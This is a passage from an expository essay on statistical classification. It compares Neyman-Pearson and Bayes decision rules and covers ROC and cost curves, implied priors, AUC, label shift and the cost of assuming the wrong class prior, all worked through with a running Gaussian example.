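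Bayesians also hold that two observations with the same likelihoods should lead to the same conclusion (the likelihood principle). The Neyman-Pearson rule violates this principle. At x = 1.80 in the running example, the likelihood ratio is 5, and with α = 0.05 the rule assigns class 1. The middle result in the three-outcome test also has a likelihood ratio of 5, but with the same cap the rule assigns class 1 only three times in eight. The decisions differ because the rule also takes into account results that could have occurred but didn't. Dennis Lindley, whom Mayo quotes, considered such results irrelevant and called the theory incoherent for using them.

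A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the rule guarantees nothing about a single case. That answer is fair for a long series of similar decisions but much weaker for a single case. Bartlett observes that an engine driver brakes on seeing a large obstruction on the line, and doesn't reason that ignoring such sights would be right on most occasions.

Mayo offers another defence, drawn from Pearson's own writings. On this error-statistical view, error rates matter because they show how easily a result could have come about if some hypothesis were false. In one of Pearson's examples, two of twelve naval shells of one type failed to pierce a steel plate, as did five of eight of another type, and nobody planned to repeat the trial. If the two types were equally good, the probability of a difference this large would be 5.2% by one method and 2.5% by another. Under a strict 5% rule,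 the second figure would lead to rejecting the hypothesis that they were equally good, but the first would not. Pearson thought that no responsible statistician would follow such a rule automatically here, and that either figure cast considerable doubt on the hypothesis.

This view can distinguish a reading of 1.7 from one of 4 because it uses the actual result. About 4.5% of class 0 cases have readings above 1.7, and about 0.003% above 4. Mayo also defends considering results that didn't occur. A researcher who relies on likelihoods alone can have a high probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and in extreme cases be certain to reject it, by sampling until the data look bad for it or choosing the rival hypothesis to fit the data. This problem is serious in open-ended research but limited when the two distributions are fixed. The likelihood ratio then averages at most 1 across class 0,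 so at most one class 0 case in twenty can have a ratio of 20 or more.

Ignoring the prior still causes trouble in another of Mayo's examples, where a patient gets a normal result from an ultrasound scan of an artery. Mayo counts this as a good indication that the artery is normal if diseased arteries would very rarely produce such a result. Suppose the scan behaves like the running example, with class 1 as the diseased arteries, and the patient's reading is 0. Only 2.3% of diseased arteries give a reading that low. But if nine in ten of the people scanned have the disease, the probability that this patient has it is still 55%.

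Mayo imagines Pearson answering that his methods aim to avoid errors whatever anyone's prior beliefs are. Pearson certainly doubted that people could supply stable priors by introspection. He worked through the legend of King Hiero, who suspects his goldsmiths of mixing cheaper metal into his crown and has Archimedes measure its density. Suppose the king will hang them only if the odds of guilt are at least 10 to 1. If he initially thinks cheating is four times as likely as honesty, he might hang them at a reading of 0.61. If he thinks the two are equally likely and expects any cheating to be on a large scale, he might wait for a reading of 0.85. Pearson was unsure whether this use of priors needs numbers that don't really exist, or is useful because it forces the king to think about them.

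His doubts are much weaker when the prior is a frequency that someone can count. Pearson himself distinguished priors based closely on past observation from those based on introspection. The share of screened people who have a disease is of the first kind. Using it in Bayes' theorem requires no subjective idea of probability, and a patient with a positive result has good reason to want to know the probability of having the disease. In practice, though, the count may come from the wrong population. A cap on the false-positive rate protects against that error as long as the distribution of class 0 stays the same.

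### When a class is a family of distributions

The lemma assumes one known distribution for each class. Statisticians call a hypothesis composite if it allows several. Suppose class 1 in the running example could have any mean above 0. The most powerful rule for a mean of 2 is the cutoff 1.645, which was calculated without using the 2, so the same rule is most powerful for every positive mean. Its power still varies, from 26% for a mean of 1 to 91% for a mean of 3. Such a rule is called uniformly most powerful. Neyman and Pearson remark that even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the different alternatives couldn't then improve the test.

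This works because the family has a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that for any two members, the density with the larger mean divided by the density with the smaller mean increases with x. Class 0 can therefore be a family too. If its mean can be any value up to 0, the false-positive rate is highest when the mean is 0, so the cutoff of 1.645 keeps the rate within the cap for every such mean.

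If the mean of class 1 could be either 2 or −2, no single rule is best for both. The best rule for a mean of 2 assigns an observation to class 1 if it is above 1.645, and the best rule for −2 does so if it is below −1.645. Each rule has almost no power when the mean is the other value. A two-sided rule with cutoffs at ±1.96 has a power of 51.6% for either mean, compared with 63.9% for the one-sided rule for the true mean.

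Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, choose among such compromises by maximising the average over the family of some function of the power. They show that when class 0 has a single distribution, the best rule compares a weighted average of the likelihood ratios with one threshold, and that the weights depend on the rule's own power against each alternative.

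## The error trade-off curve and the prior implied by each threshold

Both classical rules compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold and differ only in how the threshold is chosen. Each threshold gives a point on a plot with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false-negative rate on the vertical axis. A very high threshold gives the point (0, 1), where the rule misses every class 1 case and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold moves the point down and to the right until it reaches (1, 0), where the rule assigns every case to class 1. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, each point on this path has the lowest false-negative rate attainable at its false-positive rate. The path is called the error trade-off curve.

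In the running example, the curve passes through these points:

| Cutoff | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Threshold | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.14 | 88% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 23.6% | 1.76 | 36% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 36.1% | 3.63 | 21.6% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 62.8% | 14.2 | 6.6% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86.2% | 65 | 1.5% |

The implied prior is the π for which that row's rule is the Bayes rule when both errors cost the same.

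### Convexity and slope

The curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above the chord joining any two of its points. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each case, whether to apply the rule with cutoff 1 or the one with cutoff 2.33. This mixture has the average of their error rates, a false-positive rate of 8.4% and a miss rate of 39%, so it lies at the midpoint of the chord. The best rule with a false-positive rate of 8.4% can't miss more than the mixture, because the mixture is itself a rule with that false-positive rate. The best rule misses only 27%. The same argument works for any two rules and any weighting of the coin.

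The chord from (0, 1) to (1, 0) contains the rules that ignore the observation and decide by tossing a coin. For this reason, Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, calls a test result worthless as evidence when both error rates are 50%.

Lowering the cutoff in the running example from t to t − h, for a tiny h, creates a strip of width h where the rule now assigns class 1 instead of class 0. The false-positive rate rises by about p0(t) × h, and the false-negative rate falls by about p1(t) × h. The slope of the trade-off curve is therefore −p1(t)/p0(t), and its size is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, which is the threshold.

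A more general argument doesn't need smooth distributions. For any positive number k, consider the sum

false-negative rate + k × false-positive rate.

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected cost when the prior and costs give a Bayes threshold of k. It is therefore lowest if we answer class 1 exactly where the likelihood ratio exceeds k. So no other rule's point lies below the line of slope −k through this rule's point, and the curve touches the line there without crossing it.

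If the observations are discrete, the curve has corners. The test with low, middle and high results has corners at (0.02, 0.70) and (0.10, 0.30). The three straight pieces of its curve have slopes of −15, −5 and −1/3, which are minus the likelihood ratios of the high, middle and low results. The Neyman-Pearson rule needs to randomize only between corners. At a corner, a range of thresholds gives the same rule. For example, any threshold between 5 and 15 assigns class 1 only to high results.

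### The ROC curve

Engineers working on radio and radar drew the same curve upside down, with power on the vertical axis. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who sees a varying voltage for a fixed time and has to decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They found that the several definitions of the best observer then in use, including Neyman and Pearson's, all lead to a receiver whose output is the likelihood ratio. The observer then only has to choose an operating level, which is the threshold. They noted that this choice depends on the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors. They called the graph of detections against false alarms the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

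Changing the power of the signal gives a different ROC curve. Perception researchers adopted this distinction between the curve and the point on it. In Landy's account, d′, the distance between the class means in standard deviations, measures how well an observer can tell signal from noise, and the cutoff reflects the observer's bias towards one answer. The running example has a d′ of 2. In airport baggage screening, the prior favours a high cutoff because bombs are very rare, but the potential disaster of missing a bomb favours a low one.

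Because power is one minus the false-negative rate, the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio is concave, and its slope at each point is the threshold, without the minus sign in the slope of the error trade-off curve.

### Where the two rules meet

On the trade-off graph, the Neyman-Pearson rule is the point where the curve crosses the vertical line at α.

The Bayes rule fixes a slope instead. All rules with expected cost C lie on the line

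(1 − π) c10 × (false-positive rate) + π c01 × (false-negative rate) = C,

whose slope is −(1 − π) c10 / (π c01). Lowering C slides the line down without turning it. The lowest C that any rule can reach is the one at which the line just touches the curve, and the point of contact is the Bayes rule. The size of the line's slope is the Bayes threshold.

A rule set by capping an error rate is therefore also the Bayes rule for some combination of prior and costs. In the running example, equal costs and a prior of 21.6% are one combination that gives the rule for α = 0.05. The same rule is optimal if half of all cases belong to class 1 and a false alarm is 3.63 times as bad as a miss, or if 1% of cases belong to class 1 and a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of which error to cap matters a great deal, because capping the false-negative rate at 5% instead gives a threshold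 of 0.275 and, with equal costs, an implied prior of 78.4%.

The same reasoning works for real tests without a formula for the distributions. In the German screening study, lowering the FIT cutoff from 120 to 80 would have found about 39 more people with advanced neoplasia and caused about 39 more false alarms. Someone who prefers 120 because it minimizes expected loss must think that missing one of these people is no worse than an unnecessary colonoscopy. Going from 80 to 20 would have added about 2.3 false alarms for each extra person found, and going from 20 to 8.5 about 4.2. I doubt any health service regards the two harms as equal. A high cutoff is more likely due to a shortage of colonoscopies, which has the same effect as adding a loss to every positive result.

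### Does a cap reveal a prior?

Statisticians disagree about whether implied priors show anything about the person choosing the rule. Savage (1972) wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* that careful study of admissible rules leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well on both errors and better on at least one.

Savage and Lindley consider a person who is indifferent between two pairs of error rates, P and P′. They assume the person stays indifferent after mixing each with the same third pair, R, using the same weighted coin. On a graph of the error rates, the mixtures lie the same fraction of the way from R to P and from R to P′, so the line joining them is parallel to PP′. By moving R around the edge of the graph and changing the coin's weighting, we can cover the whole graph with parallel lines of indifference. A Bayesian's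 lines of constant expected cost are also parallel, so the person's choices look exactly like a Bayesian's.

Birnbaum accepts the assumption about coins for decisions but not for evidence. He imagines trying to find out which of two chromosomes carries a gene. He might prefer a test with error rates of 5% and 5% to one with rates of 10% and 0%, because the first gives strong evidence whatever the result. He might also be indifferent between rates of 10% and 0% and rates of 0% and 10%. But choosing between those last two tests by tossing a fair coin also gives overall rates of 5% and 5%, so under Savage and Lindley's assumption he would have to be indifferent among all three tests.

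Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, replied that Birnbaum's preference depends on knowing which test the coin picked, not only on the two error rates. Smith judged single cases by their likelihood ratios. He concluded that Neyman-Pearson theory isn't a reasonable theory of inference, so Savage and Lindley's argument was irrelevant too.

The dispute matters less for classification. Sending someone for a colonoscopy, for example, is a decision in Birnbaum's sense, so his objection doesn't apply. Still, a doctor who picks a low cutoff may think the disease is common, or may just be very worried about missing it.

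### One α for every problem

Many researchers cap the type I error rate at α = 0.05 whatever they are testing. Since the shape of the error trade-off curve differs between problems, the same cap implies different thresholds.

Suppose two problems come up equally often and have the same class prior. The class means are 2 standard deviations apart in one and 4 in the other. We can either cap the false-positive rate at 5% in each or use one likelihood-ratio threshold for both, chosen so that the average false-positive rate is still 5%.

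| | Means 2 apart | Means 4 apart | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with α = 0.05 in each | 3.63 | 0.24 | |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Power | 63.9% | 99.1% | 81.5% |
| Common threshold | 2.09 | 2.09 | |
| False-positive rate | 8.6% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Power | 73.6% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

With 1,000 cases of each class in each problem, both methods raise about 100 false alarms, but the common threshold detects about 70 more class 1 cases.

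The gain comes from the difference between the slopes at the 5% caps. Allowing slightly more false positives in the harder problem raises power by 3.63 times the increase, while allowing slightly fewer in the easier one lowers power by only 0.24 times the decrease. Shifting the allowance from the easier problem to the harder one therefore raises overall power until the two slopes are equal. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the same answer if we treat the two problems as one and let each observation include a label for the problem it came from. Each label is equally common in both classes, so it doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, and the most powerful rule with an overall cap of 5% uses a single threshold for both problems.

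Collecting more data has the same effect as moving the means apart. Averaging four times as many measurements doubles the distance between the means in standard errors, so a researcher who uses 5% for small and large samples alike is in the position just described. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* gives an example with means of 0 and 5 and a standard error of 1. If the sample mean is 2, a 5% test rejects 0 in favour of 5, although the data are 12 times as likely under a mean of 0. If we swap the hypotheses, the test rejects 5 in favour of 0. The chapter gives the sum of the two error rates as 5.12% for the 5% test (the one-sided cutoff of 1.645 gives 5.04%) and 1.24% for a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1.

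Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) described a related problem for hypotheses tested against a broad alternative, where a result can be significant at 5% even though the rejected hypothesis is probably true. In the textbook's version, 32 heads in 50 tosses and 5,098 heads in 10,000 are both about two standard errors from what a fair coin would give. If the coin is initially as likely to be fair as not, and every possible bias is equally likely if it isn't fair, the probability that it is fair is 45% after the 50 tosses and 92% after the 10,000.

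*Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, which makes α depend on the sample size. For two normal distributions and equal weights, α is 15.9% when the means are 2 standard errors apart, 2.3% at 4 standard errors and 0.6% at 5.

A serious objection is that averages can hide who bears the errors. Suppose the two problems are two groups of patients. Under the common threshold, healthy people in the group that is harder to diagnose get six times as many false alarms as those in the other. They might fairly say that more detections elsewhere don't make up for this, and that each group deserves its own guarantee. A scientist might take the same view of separate claims, since a false claim does harm however few false claims appear in other fields.

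I think this is a good argument for capping the false-positive rate separately in each group. It is a weaker argument for using the same cap in each, because with equal false-positive rates, the false-negative rate is 36% in the harder group and 1% in the easier one. Someone who wants guarantees for healthy people may well want them for sick people too.

A fixed convention also makes it harder to adjust α after seeing the result. As Chugg, Lardy and colleagues note in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, the usual guarantee requires fixing α before the analysis, even if people later change their minds about how much a false positive matters. But a researcher can choose a different α for each problem and still fix it in advance.

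### The Bayes cost curve

For a fixed rule, with both costs set to 1, the expected cost plotted against the prior π is a straight line from the false-positive rate at π = 0 to the false-negative rate at π = 1. Each point on the trade-off curve gives one such line. At any given prior, the Bayes rule is the one whose line is lowest, so the Bayes cost curve is the lower envelope of all the lines.

The Bayes cost curve is concave, so it never falls below a chord between two of its points. A fixed rule's expected cost is a straight line when plotted against the prior. For any prior between the chord's endpoints, the line for the rule that is best at that prior meets the curve there. At the endpoints, this line can't be below the curve, because no rule can beat the Bayes rule. Since the line is straight, it can't be below the chord between the endpoints either, so the curve can't be below the chord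 at the prior where the line meets it.

Concavity means that pooling groups with different priors can't lower the best achievable error rate. Suppose two equally busy clinics use the test from the running example, and class 1 makes up a tenth of patients at one clinic and nine-tenths at the other. The best rule for each clinic gets 7.0% of cases wrong. If we don't know which clinic each patient came from, we can't do better than 15.9%, because half of the pooled patients belong to class 1.

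The curve of minimum expected loss against the prior π of class 1 is zero at both ends because, when only one class exists, always answering that class is never wrong. If both errors have a loss of 1, always answering class 0 has expected loss π and always answering class 1 has expected loss 1 − π, so the curve never rises above either line. The same argument holds for unequal losses, with each rule's line running from c10 times its false-positive rate at π = 0 to c01 times its false-negative rate at π = 1. Each rule's line touches the curve where that rule is optimal, and its height above the curve at any other prior is the excess expected loss from using the wrong prior.

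### Cost curves and the convex hull

Drummond and Holte apply the same construction to classifiers learned from data in their cost curves, with the probability cost in place of π. They show that every point on an ROC graph corresponds to a line on the cost graph, and that every ROC line with slope S corresponds to a point at horizontal position 1/(1 + S). The same formula turns a threshold into an implied prior.

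The ROC points of learned classifiers needn't lie on a concave curve, but the upper edge of their convex hull, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is always concave. Choosing at random between the classifiers at neighbouring corners of this edge can reach any point on it. A classifier below the edge is never the best choice, whatever the prior and costs. The lines of the classifiers at the corners make up the lower envelope on the cost graph.

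The slopes on either side of a corner of the curve determine when the classifier at that corner is best. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples the slopes are 1.5 and 2.4, so the classifier is best when the probability cost is between 0.29 and 0.40. Another of their classifiers has a false-positive rate of 35% and a power of 70%. It beats both always predicting positive and always predicting negative only if the probability cost is between 0.33 and 0.68.

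They also compared two classifiers on Japanese credit applications, a decision tree and a much simpler rule that uses a single feature. Their cost lines cross at 0.445, which is also the share of approved applications in the dataset, so the two have the same overall error rate on that dataset. If the error rates within each class stay the same, the simple rule is better when approvals are more common than that, and the tree is better when they are rarer.

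### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, or AUC. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the running example, the AUC is 92%.

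The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores rank the cases. It doesn't depend on the prior, the costs or the cutoff, so it can't be used on its own to determine which classifier has the lower expected cost in a particular clinic. Suppose test A has a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 50%, while test B has a false-positive rate of 50% and a power of 99%. Joining each test's point to the corners of the ROC graph gives both an area of 0.745. With equal costs and a class 1 prior of 10%, test A gets 5.9% of cases wrong and test B 45.1%, compared with 10% for answering class 0 every time. At a prior of 90%, the two tests' error rates are swapped.

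The ROC curves of these two tests cross. Adams and Hand, as quoted by Drummond and Holte, point out that a summary that averages over all cost ratios is "worthless" if we know which side of the crossing the true cost ratio falls on.

The area under the curve (AUC) also doesn't measure how well people choose the cutoff. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) compared a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67. They averaged the expected cost over every split of the total cost between the two errors, treating each split as equally likely.

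| How the user sets the cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the Bayes cutoff, taking the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of positive answers equals c01 / (c01 + c10) | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases better, but it outperforms the other model only under the method that uses just the order of the scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that the average expected cost under this method is a linear function of the AUC, and they defend the AUC as a measure of classification performance on that basis. For someone who uses the scores directly as probabilities, the model with the lower AUC was the better choice here.

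## What a wrong prior does to the threshold, the error rates and the expected cost

The prior used to set a threshold can become wrong because the population changes while the threshold stays fixed. It can also be wrong from the start because someone guessed it or copied it from another hospital. The formula for the expected cost is the same in both cases, but the effect on the error rates differs.

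### A new population under an old threshold

If label shift changes the class proportions and the threshold stays fixed, both error rates stay the same and the expected cost changes linearly with π, the proportion of class 1. In the running example, a cutoff of 1 has the same expected cost at every π. The cutoff of 2.10, which is best when class 1 makes up a tenth of cases, has an expected cost that rises from 0.018 at π = 0 to 0.539 at π = 1. If class 1 grows to half of all cases, the 2.10 cutoff misclassifies 27.9% of cases, compared with 15.9% for a cutoff of 1.

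Precision can change far more than the expected cost. In terms of odds, its formula becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = (power / false-positive rate) × π / (1 − π).

For a fixed rule, the ratio of power to false-positive rate does not depend on the class prior. This ratio is 5.3 for the cutoff of 1. If the prior odds fall by a factor of ten, the odds that a positive answer is right therefore fall by the same factor.

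| π | Precision, cutoff 1 | Precision, Bayes cutoff | Power, Bayes cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 67% | 10% |

With equal costs, the Bayes rule's precision can't fall below 50%, because the rule assigns a case to class 1 only when the posterior is above 50%. A precision of 37% therefore means the cutoff is too low, unless a miss costs more than a false alarm. Raising the cutoff restores the precision, but the rule then detects far fewer class 1 cases.

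Precision can depend heavily on the class prior even when the false-positive rate is very low. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, consider a classifier that detects 60% of positives and raises a false alarm on one negative in a thousand. Its precision is 99.8% if the classes are equally common, 38% if one case in a thousand is positive, and 6% if one in ten thousand is.

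Published figures often come from test sets with a much higher share of positives than there will be in deployment. Drummond and Holte point out that this share can differ between the training data, the test data and deployment. One well-known dataset of DNA sequences has as many positives as negatives, but in real DNA the ratio of positives to negatives is more like 1 to 20. A classifier with the error rates of our cutoff of 1 would have a precision of 84% on that dataset and 21% on real DNA.

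One remedy is to build a test set with the real class proportions, but this can be impractical. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where the test set would need about 10,000 healthy people for every patient. It is much easier to measure the two error rates on whatever mix is available and put the real prior into the formula for precision. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses the same relationship to predict how a precision-recall curve will change with the class prior, and remarks that the relationship doesn't seem to be well known.

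Brabec and colleagues argue that copying the real class proportions in the test set can even make the estimate worse. If one case in a thousand is positive, a test set of 10,000 cases has about ten positives, too few to measure power well. They prove that the uncertainty about precision never exceeds the larger of the relative uncertainties about power and the false-positive rate. If we know both rates to within 10% of their values, the range of possible precisions is at most 10 percentage points wide, whatever the prior.

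The class mix of a test set can also change which classifier looks better. F1, a popular summary measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the running example, when the classes are equally common, F1 is 0.84 for the cutoff of 1 and 0.62 for the cutoff of 2.10. At π = 0.1 the order reverses, with 0.51 for the cutoff of 1 and 0.57 for the cutoff of 2.10. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick the class mix that makes a favoured method win, and recommend plotting such measures against the prior instead of reporting a single value.

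### A threshold set from the wrong prior

Lecture slides on radar detection, Purdue University's *Session 19*, list the choice of priors as one of two basic problems with the Bayesian approach, along with the choice of losses. Let a be the prior that someone assumes and π the true one. The log threshold is then off by the difference between the two log odds:

ln(threshold used) − ln(right threshold) = ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(a/(1 − a)).

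The costs cancel, so they don't affect the size of this shift. If a is too high, the threshold is too low, and the rule raises more false alarms and misses fewer class 1 cases than the optimal rule would. If a is too low, the opposite happens.

Either way, a wrong prior only moves the rule to a different point on the error trade-off curve. The rule still uses all the evidence in the observation, but it strikes the wrong balance between the two types of error.

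In the running example, the cutoff moves by half the shift in the log threshold. The table gives the results when the true prior is 0.1 and both errors cost 1.

| Assumed prior | Cutoff | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Expected cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.0907 | 0.0207 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 0.0742 | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 0.0701 | 0 |
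| 0.12 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 49.8% | 0.0705 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 0.0786 | 0.0086 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1587 | 0.0886 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 0.4871 | 0.4171 |

Assuming that the classes are equally common more than doubles the error rate, from 7.0% to 15.9%. Always answering class 0, regardless of the observation, would give an error rate of 10%. The rule does worse than this constant answer once the assumed prior for class 1 exceeds about 0.31.

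The pneumonia clinic that Lipton and colleagues imagined makes the opposite mistake if it keeps its August threshold in January. The threshold is then about 53 times too high, because it suits a prior of 0.1% and the true prior in January is 5%. If the X-ray scores behaved like our two bell curves, the August rule would detect 0.7% of pneumonia cases, while the right rule for January would detect 32%.

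### The excess cost as a gap between a tangent and a curve

Write FP(a) and FN(a) for the error rates of the rule that assumes the prior a, and J(π) for the height of the Bayes cost curve at π. The rule's expected cost at a true prior of π is

J(π, a) = (1 − π) c10 FP(a) + π c01 FN(a).

For a fixed a, this is the rule's cost line, which touches the Bayes cost curve at π = a without crossing it. Where the curve is smooth, such a line must be its tangent. Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing*, therefore write the expected cost in terms of the curve alone:

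J(π, a) = J(a) + (π − a) J′(a).

The slope J′(a) is c01 FN(a) − c10 FP(a). For an assumed prior of 0.12 in the running example, the curve's height is 0.0800 and its slope is 0.4755. Moving 0.02 to the left along the tangent gives 0.0800 − 0.0095 = 0.0705, the expected cost in the table.

The excess cost is the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve:

excess cost = J(a) + (π − a) J′(a) − J(π).

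Because the curve is concave, this gap is never negative. Varshney and Varshney show that if the curve is strictly concave, as it is here, the gap is zero only when the assumed prior is right. They also show that the gap has a single minimum as a varies, so a bigger mistake in the same direction always widens it. If the threshold is already too low, lowering it further assigns to class 1 more observations for which class 0 has the lower expected cost.

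Varshney (2011), in *Bayes Risk Error is a Bregman Divergence*, identified the excess cost as a member of a family of measures that mathematicians already knew well. To build a Bregman divergence, take a convex function F and draw its tangent at y. The divergence of x from y is the gap between the function and the tangent at x:

F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y).

This is the squared distance (x − y)² when F(x) = x², and the excess cost when F = −J, x = π and y = a. So if the prior π varies from day to day, the fixed value of a with the lowest average excess cost is the mean of π, as with squared distance.

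Swapping the true and assumed priors changes the excess cost, though not the squared distance between them. The excess cost is 0.089 if the true prior is 0.1 and we assume 0.5, but 0.120 if the true prior is 0.5 and we assume 0.1.

### Small mistakes in the prior

Near the point of contact, a smooth curve leaves its tangent slowly. For small mistakes,

excess cost ≈ ½ |J″(π)| (π − a)²,

where J″ is the second derivative of the curve. For the two bell curves with equal costs of 1,

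|J″(π)| = (φ(t) + φ(t − 2)) / (2π(1 − π)),

where φ is the standard normal density and t is the Bayes cutoff for π. At π = 0.1 this is 2.45. The approximation then gives an excess of 0.0005 for an assumed prior of 0.12, close to the exact 0.0004. For an assumed prior of 0.5 it gives 0.196, more than twice the exact figure, so it is no use for large mistakes.

Halving a small mistake in the prior divides the excess cost by about four, but only halves the change in each error rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 cases belong to class 1. Assuming a prior of 0.12 instead of the true 0.1 raises the number of false alarms from about 161 to 207 and lowers the number of misses from about 539 to 498. The total rises by only four or five misclassifications, because lowering the threshold slightly from its optimum adds almost as much cost in false alarms as it removes in misses.

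A prior of 0.12 is almost as good as the true one if only total cost matters. But it is unsuitable if the false-positive rate must stay under 2%, because it pushes the rate over that limit. It also raises the number of positive results from 622 to 708, or by 14%, which matters to a screening service with a limited number of colonoscopy appointments.

The same difference affects how many labelled cases we need to estimate the prior. If a is the share of class 1 in a random sample of N cases, the variance of a is π(1 − π)/N, so the average excess cost is about ½|J″(π)| π(1 − π)/N. At π = 0.1 this is 0.11/N. A hundred labelled cases would bring the average excess down to about 0.001, on top of an unavoidable cost of 0.070. But the false-positive rate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a lot when the right value is 1.8%, and this error shrinks only as 1/√N.

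### Rare classes and unequal costs

A mistake of 0.02 in the prior has different effects in different places, because the threshold depends on the odds.

| True prior | Assumed prior | Optimal cost | Excess cost | Excess as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.1587 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0701 | 0.0004 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 0.0012 | 13% |

In the last row, the assumed odds are three times too high, and the rule gets 1.08% of cases wrong, which is again worse than always answering class 0. Near 0.5 there is much more room for error. Drummond and Holte saw the same in their decision trees for sonar data, where many settings were close to optimal when the probability cost was near 0.5.

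The direction of the mistake also matters. If the assumed prior for class 1 is far too low, the classifier almost always answers class 0, and the expected cost approaches π c01. If it is far too high, the classifier almost always answers class 1, and the expected cost approaches (1 − π) c10. With equal costs and a true prior of 0.1, these limits are 0.1 and 0.9, so underestimating the prior can add at most 0.030 to the optimal 0.070, while overestimating it can add up to 0.830. Moderate mistakes also differ by direction. In the table for a true prior of 0.1, halving the prior adds 0.0041 and doubling it adds 0.0086.

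Unequal costs can reverse this. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the optimal expected cost at π = 0.1 is 0.660, in units of one false alarm. Halving the assumed prior adds 0.065 to that cost, and doubling it adds 0.041. Always answering class 0 would have an expected cost of 10. For a rare disease that is dangerous to miss, I would therefore rather guess the prior slightly too high than slightly too low.

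### More observations of each case

Stronger evidence makes the prior less important. Suppose we can take n independent observations of each case instead of one, all from the same class. The likelihood ratios multiply, and in the running example the rule compares the average observation with

1 + ln(threshold) / (2n).

A wrong prior shifts this cutoff by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the spread of the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift becomes small relative to that spread as n grows. With a true prior of 0.1 and an assumed prior of 0.5, the expected costs are as follows.

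| Observations per case | Optimal cost | Cost assuming 0.5 | Excess cost | Ratio of the two costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0701 | 0.1587 | 0.0886 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 0.0122 | 0.0228 | 0.0105 | 1.86 |
| 16 | 0.000018 | 0.000032 | 0.000013 | 1.72 |

The excess cost shrinks towards zero, but the ratio doesn't shrink towards 1. It tends to 1/(2√(π(1 − π))), which is 1.67 here. To see why, write r for the factor by which the assumed odds differ from the true odds. When n is large, the wrong prior multiplies the false-positive rate by about √r and the false-negative rate by about 1/√r, compared with the optimal rule. Under the optimal rule, the two kinds of error contribute about equally to the expected cost. The ratio therefore tends to

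½ (√r + 1/√r).

The assumed odds are 1 and the true odds are 1/9, so r = 9 and the limit is ½ (3 + 1/3) = 1.67. The limit is 1.06 if the odds are off by a factor of 2, and 5.05 if they are off by a factor of 100.

These factors are small next to what additional observations can do. When n is large, the Bayes rule's expected cost for two known distributions is about

(K/√n) e^(−nC),

and Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, point out that the prior affects only the constant K. The rate C is the Chernoff information, which measures how hard the two distributions are to confuse. It is defined as

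C = −ln min ∫ p0(x)^s p1(x)^(1−s) dx,

with the minimum taken over s between 0 and 1. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means δ apart, it is δ²/8, or 0.5 in the running example. Each further observation then divides the expected cost by at least e^0.5, or 1.65. One extra observation is therefore about enough to make up for assuming equal classes when class 1 makes up a tenth of cases.

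The prior can't change the rate because it enters the expected cost only as a fixed multiplier. The Bayes rule chooses the cheaper answer at each possible set of observations, so its expected cost is

∫ min((1 − π) c10 p0, π c01 p1),

where p0 and p1 now stand for the probabilities of the whole set. Let m be the smaller and M the larger of the two numbers (1 − π) c10 and π c01. The expected cost must then be between m and M times the integral of min(p0, p1), which contains neither priors nor costs. With equal costs and π = 0.1, it is between 0.1 and 0.9 times that integral. To find the exponential rate, we take logs and divide by n, and the effect of a fixed factor such as 0.1 or 0.9 vanishes as n grows.

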